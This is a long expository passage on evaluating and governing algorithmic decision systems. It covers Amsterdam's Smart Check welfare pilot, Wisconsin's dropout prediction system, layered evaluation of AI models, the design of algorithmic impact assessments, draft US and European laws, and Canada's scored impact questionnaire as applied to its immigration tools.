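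Before any pilot, the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few institutions do, and found that they had a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

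The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and among the other cases they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between problems and the circumstances typical of non-Western applicants. The gap in wrong flags by nationality almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting widened a gap it wasn't meant to address, between full-time parents and other applicants.

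Meanwhile, the city had lost the support of its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. After officials first presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council persuaded them to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A 2024 notice of an article on the project, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check*, mentions only the council's "valuable input". The elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month for which officials had planned the pilot.

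The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The pattern of wrong flags reversed:

| | More often wrongly flagged: nationality | More often wrongly flagged: sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

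The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low, as one might expect after training on data full of problem cases, and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed to the gap between the sexes. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 4.

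Accounts disagree about the pilot's design. MIT Technology Review describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications, which was the comparison it most needed.

### Whether Smart Check should have begun

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

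The process arguably worked. The city defined success, tested for it on a limited scale and stopped when the model fell short, before the model became a routine part of the welfare system. Many governments have done much worse. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project should not have begun. He grants that officials used every tool the field of responsible AI recommends, but says they applied them to "fundamentally a bad idea", because nobody can legitimately judge citizens on such predictions. He also warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that there would always be smaller groups to check. He would have preferred an algorithm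 that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it.

Stopping had a drawback too, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased, according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision", since many of de Zwart's objections also apply to the caseworkers.

The pilot was decent evidence that this version of the model was no better than caseworkers. It could not settle whether a city should profile people who apply for welfare, and a better result would not have answered the Participation Council's objection. Officials could have put that question to the elected council in 2019, before spending the money.

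### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin schools

Smart Check predicted poorly, whereas Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, predicted well but may still have achieved little. The Wisconsin system uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8 to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time, and counsellors use the results to decide whom to help.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System with nearly a decade of state data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Almost 97% of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it rated high-risk. To find out whether the ratings helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of a cut-off between risk categories. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so the label probably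 explains any difference in their outcomes. The higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the system may have helped somewhat or not at all. Schools may have lacked the guidance or money to act on a high-risk rating.

Randomised trials elsewhere were also discouraging. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

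Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a given school, test scores and other personal facts were only weakly related to graduation. They argue that the state could choose students using school and district information alone and raise graduation by at least as much as individual scores would. They assume that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helps students with low test scores, individual data could still be valuable. They caution against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

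An agency should therefore compare a model with the simplest rule that might do the same job, as well as with using no model. In Wisconsin, that rule would be to send more help to the schools with the most dropouts.

### Models without a fixed use

Epic at least knew that hospitals would use its model to look for sepsis. The developer of a large language model sells it to companies that may turn it into a tutor, a legal assistant or a benefits adviser, and the developer can't test the model in settings it doesn't know about. The companies usually can't see how the model works.

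Neumann and Singh (2026) describe the resulting problem in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another supplier's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each component might pass its own test. An auditor who tests only the finished chatbot could spot the bad result but would struggle to find its cause. Publishing the language model's internal workings would not solve this problem, because the other components would remain hidden. The cause is even harder to trace with AI agents, since they may make a new choice of tools for each task.

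*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a model produces when tested by itself, such as how often it states falsehoods. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the model for some purpose, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and society once many people use it. Weidinger and her colleagues found that most existing evaluations belonged to the capability layer. The medical advice trial described earlier belongs to the human interaction layer, and in it people using the models did not match the strong results the models achieved alone.

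In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), an attempt to bring such tests into a single programme. ARIA combines tests of the model, red teaming (in which people try to make an application fail) and field testing (in which people use the application much as they would in ordinary life). Its pilot used low-risk tasks, including planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. These tasks made field testing safer to try, but the results are a poor guide to what would happen if the same models advised people on debt or illness.

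The deployer, who knows the users and the purpose, therefore has to do most of the testing in the setting where the system is used. It can run a chatbot silently or in a small pilot, much as a hospital can with a sepsis model. But the results apply only to one combination of model, instructions, filters and data, and the developer may replace the model a month later. The deployer needs a contract that requires advance notice of such changes, and a stored set of its own real cases for repeating the test.

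## What an algorithmic impact assessment should contain

A deployer that has tested a system in its own setting still has to decide what to record, who may read the record and whether anyone can object before the system goes into use. Designers of algorithmic impact assessments try to settle these questions in advance, borrowing heavily from environmental law.

### The environmental model

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and to publish what they find. This duty is procedural, so an agency that has studied and disclosed the effects of several options may still choose one of the more harmful ones.

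*Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report from the American research institute Data & Society, gives an example of an environmental impact assessment. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to build dozens of gas wells in Wyoming on land belonging to the federal Bureau of Land Management. It hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, looked for threatened species and historic remains, and graded the likely damage by severity. They compared the plan with a smaller, less damaging one and with building no wells. The bureau published the assessment, took public comments, weighed the damage against the demand for energy and issued the permit.

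Comparing a proposed system with building nothing would be useful for software too. Selbst and colleagues criticize designers for overlooking this option when they go straight to building a model.

A published assessment also gives opponents something to challenge in court. Judges have found some assessments inadequate, including the one for the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Over the decades, such cases have clarified what an assessment must cover. But the courts have protected some people better than others. Data & Society cite research on assessments that omitted harm to the communities, often minority ones, living closest to dangerous facilities and included too little about alternative sites.

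Andrew Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements", modeled on environmental impact statements, before adopting predictive software. A department would have to evaluate how well each available option works and how it might discriminate, then let the public comment. Police in Oakland, for example, might have compared PredPol with hot spots policing and with their existing patrols. The department would still make the choice, as an agency does under NEPA, but residents would know much more about it.

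### The AI Now proposal

The AI Now Institute extended the idea to all public agencies. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, grant that NEPA has not ended environmental damage, but credit it with making federal agencies more sensitive to the environment and with informing the public about complicated science. Their own process has five stages:

1. *Review before purchase.* The agency begins the assessment before it commits itself to a system, while it can still negotiate or walk away.
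2. *Disclosure.* The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system and describes each system it uses or wants to use. It also publishes its own assessment of the likely harms and a plan for giving outside researchers access.
3. *Public comment.* Residents and experts respond, and the agency answers their questions.
4. *Challenge.* Anyone who thinks the agency hid a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
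5. *Renewal.* The agency repeats the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. If little has changed, a short update is enough.

The review has to cover systems an agency did not buy. The data analysis company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its software for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

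Disclosure could be valuable even if the later stages worked badly. Students at the University of Maryland asked agencies in all fifty states for records on criminal risk scores, and sometimes had to explain to officials what such algorithms were. With a public list of systems, officials would know which ones their agencies used, and outsiders could request the right records.

Reisman and colleagues suggest that each agency write a definition, suited to its work, of the systems it must assess. They don't want an agency to assess the spell-checker that an official uses on meeting notes, but they do want it to assess software that evaluates teachers or assigns children to schools. The European Union's legal definition of profiling could be a starting point, but it covers only systems that evaluate individuals, so it would miss policing software that forecasts crime by location.

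An agency could use this flexibility to exclude its most controversial system from assessment. Reisman and colleagues would therefore require every agency to publish its definition, even if it believes it has no systems to assess, so that the public can object. They also want the definition to cover more than software. An agency assessing a pretrial risk score would have to study how judges interpret it. Much of Kentucky's racial gap in bail decisions arose in how judges interpreted the scores.

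Trade secrecy is another obstacle, because a vendor may refuse to let anyone examine its product. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a system may have commercial value, but doubt that this applies to the system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They want contracts to require vendors to waive secrecy over tests of performance and unequal effects. Because the review comes before purchase, a vendor that refuses can lose the sale. That threat is weaker when the vendor already supplies the rest of an agency's software, as Epic does in many hospitals.

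Researchers should get access to the system soon after it starts running, for example within six months. They would often need its inputs, outputs and past decisions but not its source code. Reisman and colleagues prefer such access to relying on explanations of individual decisions, because the explanation for a single police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men.

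The right to challenge goes further than NEPA. Reisman and colleagues want the public to be able to stop a system that "fails to benefit affected communities", and the agency to explain why the system will do those communities more good than harm. A court can fairly easily decide whether an agency left a system off its list, but it is much harder to judge whether a risk score benefits a neighbourhood, and the proposal sets no standard for courts to apply.

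### Ten components

The AI Now proposal is one way to arrange an assessment. To find out what any arrangement needs, the Data & Society team compared five existing kinds of assessment, covering public budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy. They identified ten components common to all five, and ways in which each can fail. The components fall fairly naturally into pairs:

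| What the designers must settle | Components | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to whom | Source of legitimacy; actor and forum | A company acts as its own judge |
| When to assess | Catalysing event; time frame | The assessment comes too late to change the system |
| What the public can see and do | Public access; public consultation | Officials hold a consultation because they must, and ignore it |
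| Who investigates, and how | Assessors; method | Assessors use a checklist that developers can fill in without studying real effects |
| What counts, and what follows | Impacts; harms and redress | Assessors overlook a harm, so nobody repairs it |

The *source of legitimacy* is the law or accepted norm that gives the assessment its force. The *actor* is the organisation that must explain itself, and the *forum* is the body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. In the Wyoming case, NEPA was the source of legitimacy, Anadarko the actor and the Bureau of Land Management the forum. The *catalysing event* is what triggers the assessment, which in Wyoming was the application to build on federal land. The *time frame* determines whether the assessment happens before or after launch and how often it recurs.

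*Public access* lets people read the assessment, and *public consultation* lets them contribute to it. The *assessors* (the hired consultants in Wyoming) should be independent of both the actor and the forum. *Method* covers their techniques and kinds of expertise. *Redress* is what an injured person can get afterwards.

Data & Society concludes that a company's voluntary audit of its own product does not make the company accountable, because the company answers to no outside forum. For example, in 2018, after its platform had played a part in violence in Myanmar, Facebook hired a consulting firm to assess the platform's effect on human rights there. The consultants interviewed about 60 people, and Facebook published their report. But no law required Facebook to publish anything, and no outside body could make it follow the recommendations.

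Even a legal duty may not be enough if companies can choose how to comply, because they may reduce it to paperwork. Selbst examined this risk in a 2021 analysis of firms.

The team does not recommend one arrangement of the ten components, because it thinks different fields need different arrangements. Its list is therefore most useful for finding gaps. For instance, a legislator can use it to check whether a bill names a forum, but not to decide how much power that forum should have.

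### Impacts and harms

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf et al., 2021) distinguishes impacts from harms, though the two words can mean the same thing in ordinary speech. A harm is something a person suffers, and an impact is a measure that assessors construct to represent harms so that an institution can act on them. If a hiring tool makes more errors for women than for men, the difference in error rates is an impact, and the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on a job.

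A poorly chosen impact can hide a serious harm. Suppose a city uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and stops payments for six weeks during each investigation. The assessors define the impact as the gap between two groups in the share of honest claimants the model flags. The model flags 500 of the 10,000 honest claimants in each group, so the measured impact is zero. But if 10% of those 500 people have no savings in one group and 60% in the other, 50 people in the first group and 300 in the second may be unable to pay their rent.

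Someone who lives on benefits could have told the assessors to measure the weeks people go without payment. This is a large part of the case for letting affected people help define the impacts as well as comment on the results.

Metcalf and colleagues also argue that choosing which impact to measure and deciding who is responsible for it are parts of the same process. In the benefits example, a city that counts only the model's errors can hold the vendor to account, but if it counts weeks without payment, it has to answer for its own slow investigations. Both therefore have an interest in how the assessors define the impact, and neither has much reason to choose the definition that suits claimants.

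The distinction matters even for a system that works perfectly. Data & Society point out that face recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a mistake, and can discourage people from attending a protest even when it is accurate. An assessor who measures only error rates would miss the second harm. Reisman and colleagues add harms of representation, in which a system demeans a group without denying anyone a job or a loan. They cite Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

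There is a decent argument against defining impacts separately for every system. If each city chooses its own measures, nobody can compare the results, and a city can choose measures that make it look good. Reisman and colleagues prefer that agencies list potential harms in advance so that assessments are complete and comparable.

Data & Society agree that assessors need common measures, but warn that any measure will leave out some harms. In Menlo Park, California, for example, consultants assessed a proposed development by its effect on the city's budget. This let them compare its effects on schools, policing and jobs in dollars, but a worse education would count only to the extent that it cost the city money.

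A regulator could require a few common measures and let affected people add others. Someone would still have to decide which additions the deployer must act on, and that depends on how much power participants have.

### Arguments over participation

Affected people may know how a decision fits into their lives, which forms confuse them and what happens when an office makes a mistake. Developers rarely learn these things from data. Environmental assessors have sometimes missed facts that must have been plain to residents. In Corpus Christi, Texas, they failed to anticipate that a highway would further isolate a historically Black neighbourhood already shaped by segregation. The residents later won a settlement from the federal highway authorities, which Reisman and colleagues put at several million dollars.

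Participants' knowledge also has limits, so participation is better for identifying what to measure than for measuring it. A dozen benefit claimants can tell a city that suspended payments cause evictions, but the city needs data to find out how many evictions there will be and whether the model flags one group more often.

The people affected by an algorithm are also harder to find than those affected by a gas well. People who live near a proposed well can usually see that it concerns them, whereas a future job applicant doesn't know that software will score them. Those who do come forward may disagree. Landowners, hunters, tribal organisations and chambers of commerce compete for influence over environmental assessments, and there is no reason to expect more agreement among parents whose children are competing for places at the same schools.

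Reisman and colleagues worry that outside review could become "an unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, who would test public systems without pay. Data & Society call consultation exploitative when it takes people's time and effort without recognising it, and suggest paying participants in some cases. Vulnerable people may be least able to give up a day's wages to attend a meeting. Reisman and colleagues suggest that governments fund an independent oversight body, compensate outside auditors and support community boards that review research proposals. Because this costs money, a government would probably have to reserve full participation for its most consequential systems.

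A more basic worry is that people may be consulted about a system they have no power to reject. Amsterdam's Participation Council could change the design of the Smart Check welfare model but could not stop the pilot. Officials may have had good reasons for this limit, since an unelected committee has no right to overrule an elected government. But people who notice that they have no say in whether a model is used may reasonably decline to help next time.

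An agency can give participants some influence but no veto by consulting them before it writes the specification, publishing its reasons for rejecting their advice, and letting an independent body decide what happens next.

### A design for NHS medical images

The Ada Lovelace Institute designed an impact assessment for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment: A Case Study in Healthcare* (2022). The NHS was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. Under this design, applicants would have to complete the assessment to get access to the images.

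Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train a model that detects lung cancer. It would go through seven steps:

1. The company's team fills in a template on the system's purpose, the people it will affect, what could go wrong and how the team might prevent it.
2. A data access committee filters the applications and decides which ones proceed.
3. The team attends a workshop at which a panel of patients and members of the public discusses the likely effects.
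4. The team adds what it learned to the template.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access, taking into account the risks and the team's plans for reducing them.
6. The completed assessment goes online, where anyone can read it.
7. The team revises the assessment as the project changes.

In Data & Society's terms, the company is the actor and the committee is the forum. The committee has power over the company without needing to issue fines, because it can refuse access to the images the company wants. The workshop also comes early, so if patients say that people without easy access to a family doctor rarely get an X-ray in time, the team can still look for more varied data or change the model's intended use.

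The company writes the assessment itself, which might tempt it to play down the risks. The workshop and the committee's review are meant to counter this, but both depend partly on what the company chooses to disclose.

Much about a system is also unknown when it is assessed this early. The panel has to imagine how hospitals would use a product that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can yet say whether radiologists will trust it too much or how many false alarms a busy ward can handle. The committee has less power once it has handed over the images, and a company with another source of scans could avoid the process. A hospital that buys the finished product would therefore need its own assessment.

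### Two proposed laws

The NHS could attach conditions to the use of its own data, but legislators would have to impose a duty on organisations that want nothing from a public body. Two drafts of such a duty differ sharply on who would read the resulting assessment.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to assess automated systems used in important decisions about people. Members of Congress first introduced a version in 2019, according to EPIC (2025), an American privacy group that supports the bill. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the latest Senate version in June 2025. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the House version that September, and her office says it targets large companies. LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, lists only Democrats as sponsors in the House. Both bills were still in committee at the end of August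 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

The other draft is a template that any legislature could adopt, the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). The institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for better law. Its rules cover public authorities. The table sets the two drafts side by side:

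| | Algorithmic Accountability Act | European Law Institute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The company | The public authority, with an audit by independent experts for high-risk systems |
| Who reads the full assessment | The company | The supervisory authority and the public, though the public copy leaves out secrets |
| What the regulator gets | A summary before launch and every year | The full report |
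| What the public gets | A few facts about each system, and a yearly overview of trends | The full report without secrets, for as long as the system is in use and at least a year afterwards |
| How the public takes part | The company consults affected groups "to the extent possible" | At least 30 days of consultation on high-risk systems |

The American bill would require a company to assess the whole decision process as well as the software, so a lender would have to study how its staff use a score. The company would have to describe the process that the system replaces, including its known failings, and compare the system's performance in tests with its performance in use. It would also have to check whether performance differs by race, sex, age, disability and other traits, and by combinations of them. If it rejected advice from the people it consulted, it would have to record why.

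Little of this would reach the public. The bill expressly lets companies keep the full assessment private. They would send only summaries to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the bill. The FTC would publish part of each summary in a searchable database, including the company's name, the kind of decision, the sources of the data and any way to appeal. Someone refused a loan could find out that the lender uses an automated system and how to contest the decision. But the database would not have to include test results, so this person might not learn whether the system works worse for people like them.

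Companies may be more candid in their assessments if they can keep them private, since a company that must publish every problem it finds has a reason not to look very hard. But then the regulator has to be able to spot a bad summary. The bill provides for at least 50 staff in a new technology bureau at the FTC and allows 25 more for enforcement. State attorneys general could also sue. The FTC would have two years to write the regulations, which would take effect two years after that.

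Outsiders would see far more under the European Law Institute's rules. Legislatures would list some systems that always need an assessment and some that never do, and a published questionnaire would determine whether the rest need one. For a high-risk system, experts with no ties to the authority or the vendor would audit the assessment, and could examine the source code and test the system. The authority would then publish the assessment and the audit, consult the public and give a reasoned final opinion. It would review the system after six months of use and at least every two years after that.

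The comparison is a little unfair to the American bill, because citizens have a stronger claim to know how their government decides than how a private lender does. The European rules also have weaknesses. The authority's report must include results from final testing, and the formal consultation comes after the experts have audited it. By then, the authority has spent most of the money and will be reluctant to change much. It may consult representatives of the public earlier, when it decides what to study, but it doesn't have to.

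The institute's sample questionnaire also lets an authority take ten points off its risk score if another authority has assessed the same system in a comparable context. This is generous, given that using a secret algorithm might add only one point. Much depends on how strictly people interpret "comparable". Four American health systems used the Epic sepsis model for the same purpose but needed quite different cut-offs.

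The drafts also differ in what happens after an assessor finds a serious problem. An American company would have to try to remove or reduce the harm, and justify in its records any that it left in place. The European rules are closer to NEPA in that the authority still decides whether to use the system, and the institute states that its assessment "is not a licensing procedure". The supervisory authority could order an authority to stop using a system, or ask a court to, but only if the assessment was missing or inadequate. Affected people and campaign groups could complain on the same ground, go to court if the complaint failed, and challenge individual decisions made with the system. If an authority had properly documented that a system was likely to harm people, those people and groups would need some other law to stop it.

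## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

Under the European Law Institute's draft rules, points determine whether a system needs an assessment. Canada's federal government scores the assessment itself. Officials answer a questionnaire about a system, most answers carry points, and the total places the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines what the department must do before it uses the system.

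The questionnaire is therefore a simple algorithm, much like the Public Safety Assessment. Researchers based that pretrial tool's points on past cases, whereas the Canadian questionnaire was developed from best practices and consultation, according to its official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The guide comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments.

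### Which systems it covers

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to complete the questionnaire. The directive covers any system that makes or helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Such decisions include granting a benefit, admitting a visitor to Canada and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive binds about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

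The definition covers software that follows hand-written rules as well as AI. It also covers software that only gives an official a score or a summary, so a department can't avoid an assessment by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

The directive also has considerable exemptions. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding law, or the Canadian Armed Forces, though it does cover the Department of National Defence. National security systems are exempt, but the secretariat advises departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Departments don't have to assess laboratory prototypes or software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, but they do have to assess pilots that affect real people. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly, for example by using them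 on a new group of people.

### From answers to a level

The current version has 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups the project serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it and who answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether officials can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
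| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, sources |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to manage the risks. They are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, an appeal process and a privacy assessment.

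Mitigation works as an all-or-nothing discount. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62 of the 77, has 15% deducted from its risk score. A department with 61 gets no deduction. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Percentage | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–42 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 43–84 |
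| III | High | 51–75% | 85–126 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 127–169 |

A system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is in Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. The discount changes the level only when the score is just above a boundary. Even with the discount, a system with 110 risk points would stay in Level III, and one with all 169 would stay in Level IV.

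A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it publishes the results on the government's open data website.

### What each level requires

The duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Duty | How it grows with the level |
|---|---|
| Peer review | None at Level I, at least one expert from Level II, at least two at Level IV |
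| Notice | None at Level I, a plain-language notice from Level II, and a public description of the system as well from Level III |
| Explanation | A general published explanation at Level I, and from Level II an explanation to each person who is denied a benefit or service |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV |
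| Approval | No special approval at Levels I and II, the department's most senior official at Level III, the Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) at Level IV |

The reviewers can include academics, paid consultants and researchers from non-profit groups. The department must publish their review, or a plain summary of it, before launch.

The largest step is from Level II to Level III. At Level II, software may refuse an application without human involvement, as long as the applicant gets an explanation.

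The secretariat consulted on changes to the directive until January 2025, according to the government wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. *Policy Summer Reading List*, from the advertising trade association IAB Canada, reports an updated version in summer 2025. The update keeps the four levels but requires departments to approve their published assessments on a regular schedule, whereas the 2023 text required departments only to review and update them.

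### How two work permit tools scored 52

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two tools on work permit applications from people already in the country. The tools follow rules written by staff. They identify routine applications, approve their eligibility automatically, and sort the rest by complexity for officers. They can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application.

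IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the two tools a combined score of 52 and places them in Level II. The points came from these answers:

| Part of the questionnaire | Points | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | 2 | Service would be slow or inefficient without the tools (2) |
| Risk profile | 7 | Very high stakes (4), public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3) |
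| Decision | 1 | Immigration services (1) |
| Impact | 20 | The task requires judgement (4), one part of the department built the tools and another uses them (4) |
| Data | 22 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4) |

The department also earned 35 mitigation points, but these did not reduce its impact score. It used an older version of the questionnaire, but 52 points would still be Level II on the current scale, at 31% of the maximum.

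Different answers to a few questions could have lowered the level, even if the tools made the same decisions about the same people. The total would fall to 40 points, or 24% of the current maximum, if the people who built the tools also used them, the data came from a single source, the tools had no link to other IT systems, and those answers scored zero, as "no" did on the other risk questions. That score would put the tools at Level I, which requires no peer review and no notice to applicants.

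Moving up a level would be much harder. The impact questions contributed 20 of the 52 points. If the department had scored the current maximum on those questions, which is also 52, the total would have been 84, still just inside Level II. Reaching Level III would have taken another point or two, perhaps for recording that the applicants were particularly vulnerable. This calculation is rough because the questions have changed between versions, but it suggests that severe effects alone may not be enough for a high rating.

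### What goes wrong when harms become points

Adding up points puts very different things on the same scale. In the work permit assessment, a link to another IT system added as many points as very high stakes. The department rated the effects on rights, on equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment as "little to no impact", and these five answers together added only 5 points.

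The current maximums make the problem worse. A system could get every available point for its project, its decision and its impact and still have only 82 points, or 49%, if it scored nothing in the other three areas. Any real system would score something there, since it has to use some data, but it can reach Level III only with the help of points for technical features, however badly it might hurt people. Setting the level by the worst single effect would avoid this and be closer to the European approach, which does not average across rights.

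The department also answers the questions itself, and several of its answers in the work permit assessment are debatable. IRCC answered that the applicants were not particularly vulnerable, though a foreign worker whose job depends on a permit might be. It answered "no", for zero points, when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", but stated elsewhere in the assessment that the public may not see the rules.

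IRCC's answer about economic interests is harder to judge. The question covers the effects of the decision, and losing permission to work affects a person's income. IRCC chose "little to no impact" because the tools can only approve eligibility, and officers make every refusal. That is a fair description of the tools' direct effects, but they also determine which applications get a streamlined process. IRCC lists faster decisions as the tools' main benefit, so being left in the slower queue can matter to applicants too.

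Uncertainty can also lower the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, an unknown answer scores the same as the lowest-risk one, so a department that never investigated a possible harm may score lower than one that investigated and found it.

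Under the mitigation discount, the department in the earlier example, whose system has 95 risk points, no longer needs a human to make the final decision once it earns its 62nd mitigation point. It might have earned that point for a documented procedure that does little to protect the people concerned. The 15% limit keeps the damage small for systems well above a boundary, but the discount is hard to defend at the boundary between Levels II and III, where it can remove an important safeguard because the department has documented others.

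### Why a government might score anyway

An early version of the questionnaire took 35 minutes to complete, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. Collecting the answers takes longer, and the secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. The whole process still takes much less work than an independent audit, which a government with hundreds of systems can't do for every one.

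The questionnaire is also uniform, so outsiders can compare systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool gives it 30 points, which puts it in Level I. The tool looks for claims where a recalculation would change nothing. It scored lower than the work permit tools on the same version of the questionnaire, even though it uses machine learning, a more sophisticated technology, and they don't.

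Because the answers are public, critics can also object to a particular one and calculate how much it changes the score. The objections above to IRCC's answers were possible only because the department had to give a definite answer to each question. In a narrative report, an official could hide the same judgements in pages of reassuring prose.

The best argument for the questionnaire is probably that its score determines which duties apply. An official who would rather not pay for a peer review can't simply decide that a system doesn't need one. The official could slant the answers to get a lower score, but would have to do so in a published document.

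To provide these advantages, the score only has to sort systems into four groups well enough that the dangerous ones get more scrutiny, even if it doesn't measure harm accurately. If that is enough, the government could keep the points and add a minimum level for any system with a severe effect on rights, health or income. The questionnaire would take the same effort to fill in, and a department could no longer offset such an effect with good answers about its data.

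### Visa applicants and the triage models

IRCC also uses machine learning on visitor visa applications from abroad. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a government briefing, it started in 2018 with applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated those two models and added a third to cover all other countries. The models approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications and sort the rest for officers. As an example of straightforward applications, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives those from certain applicants whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.

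The department published its assessment of the visa system the same month, with a rating of Level II. The accompanying peer review, by the National Research Council, dates from 2018. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover all the considerations in the directive, which came later. The reviewers also could not have examined the third model, which did not yet exist.

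In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Tamura and colleagues compared the assessment and the peer review with what applicants write online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada and used software to group them by topic. They then closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

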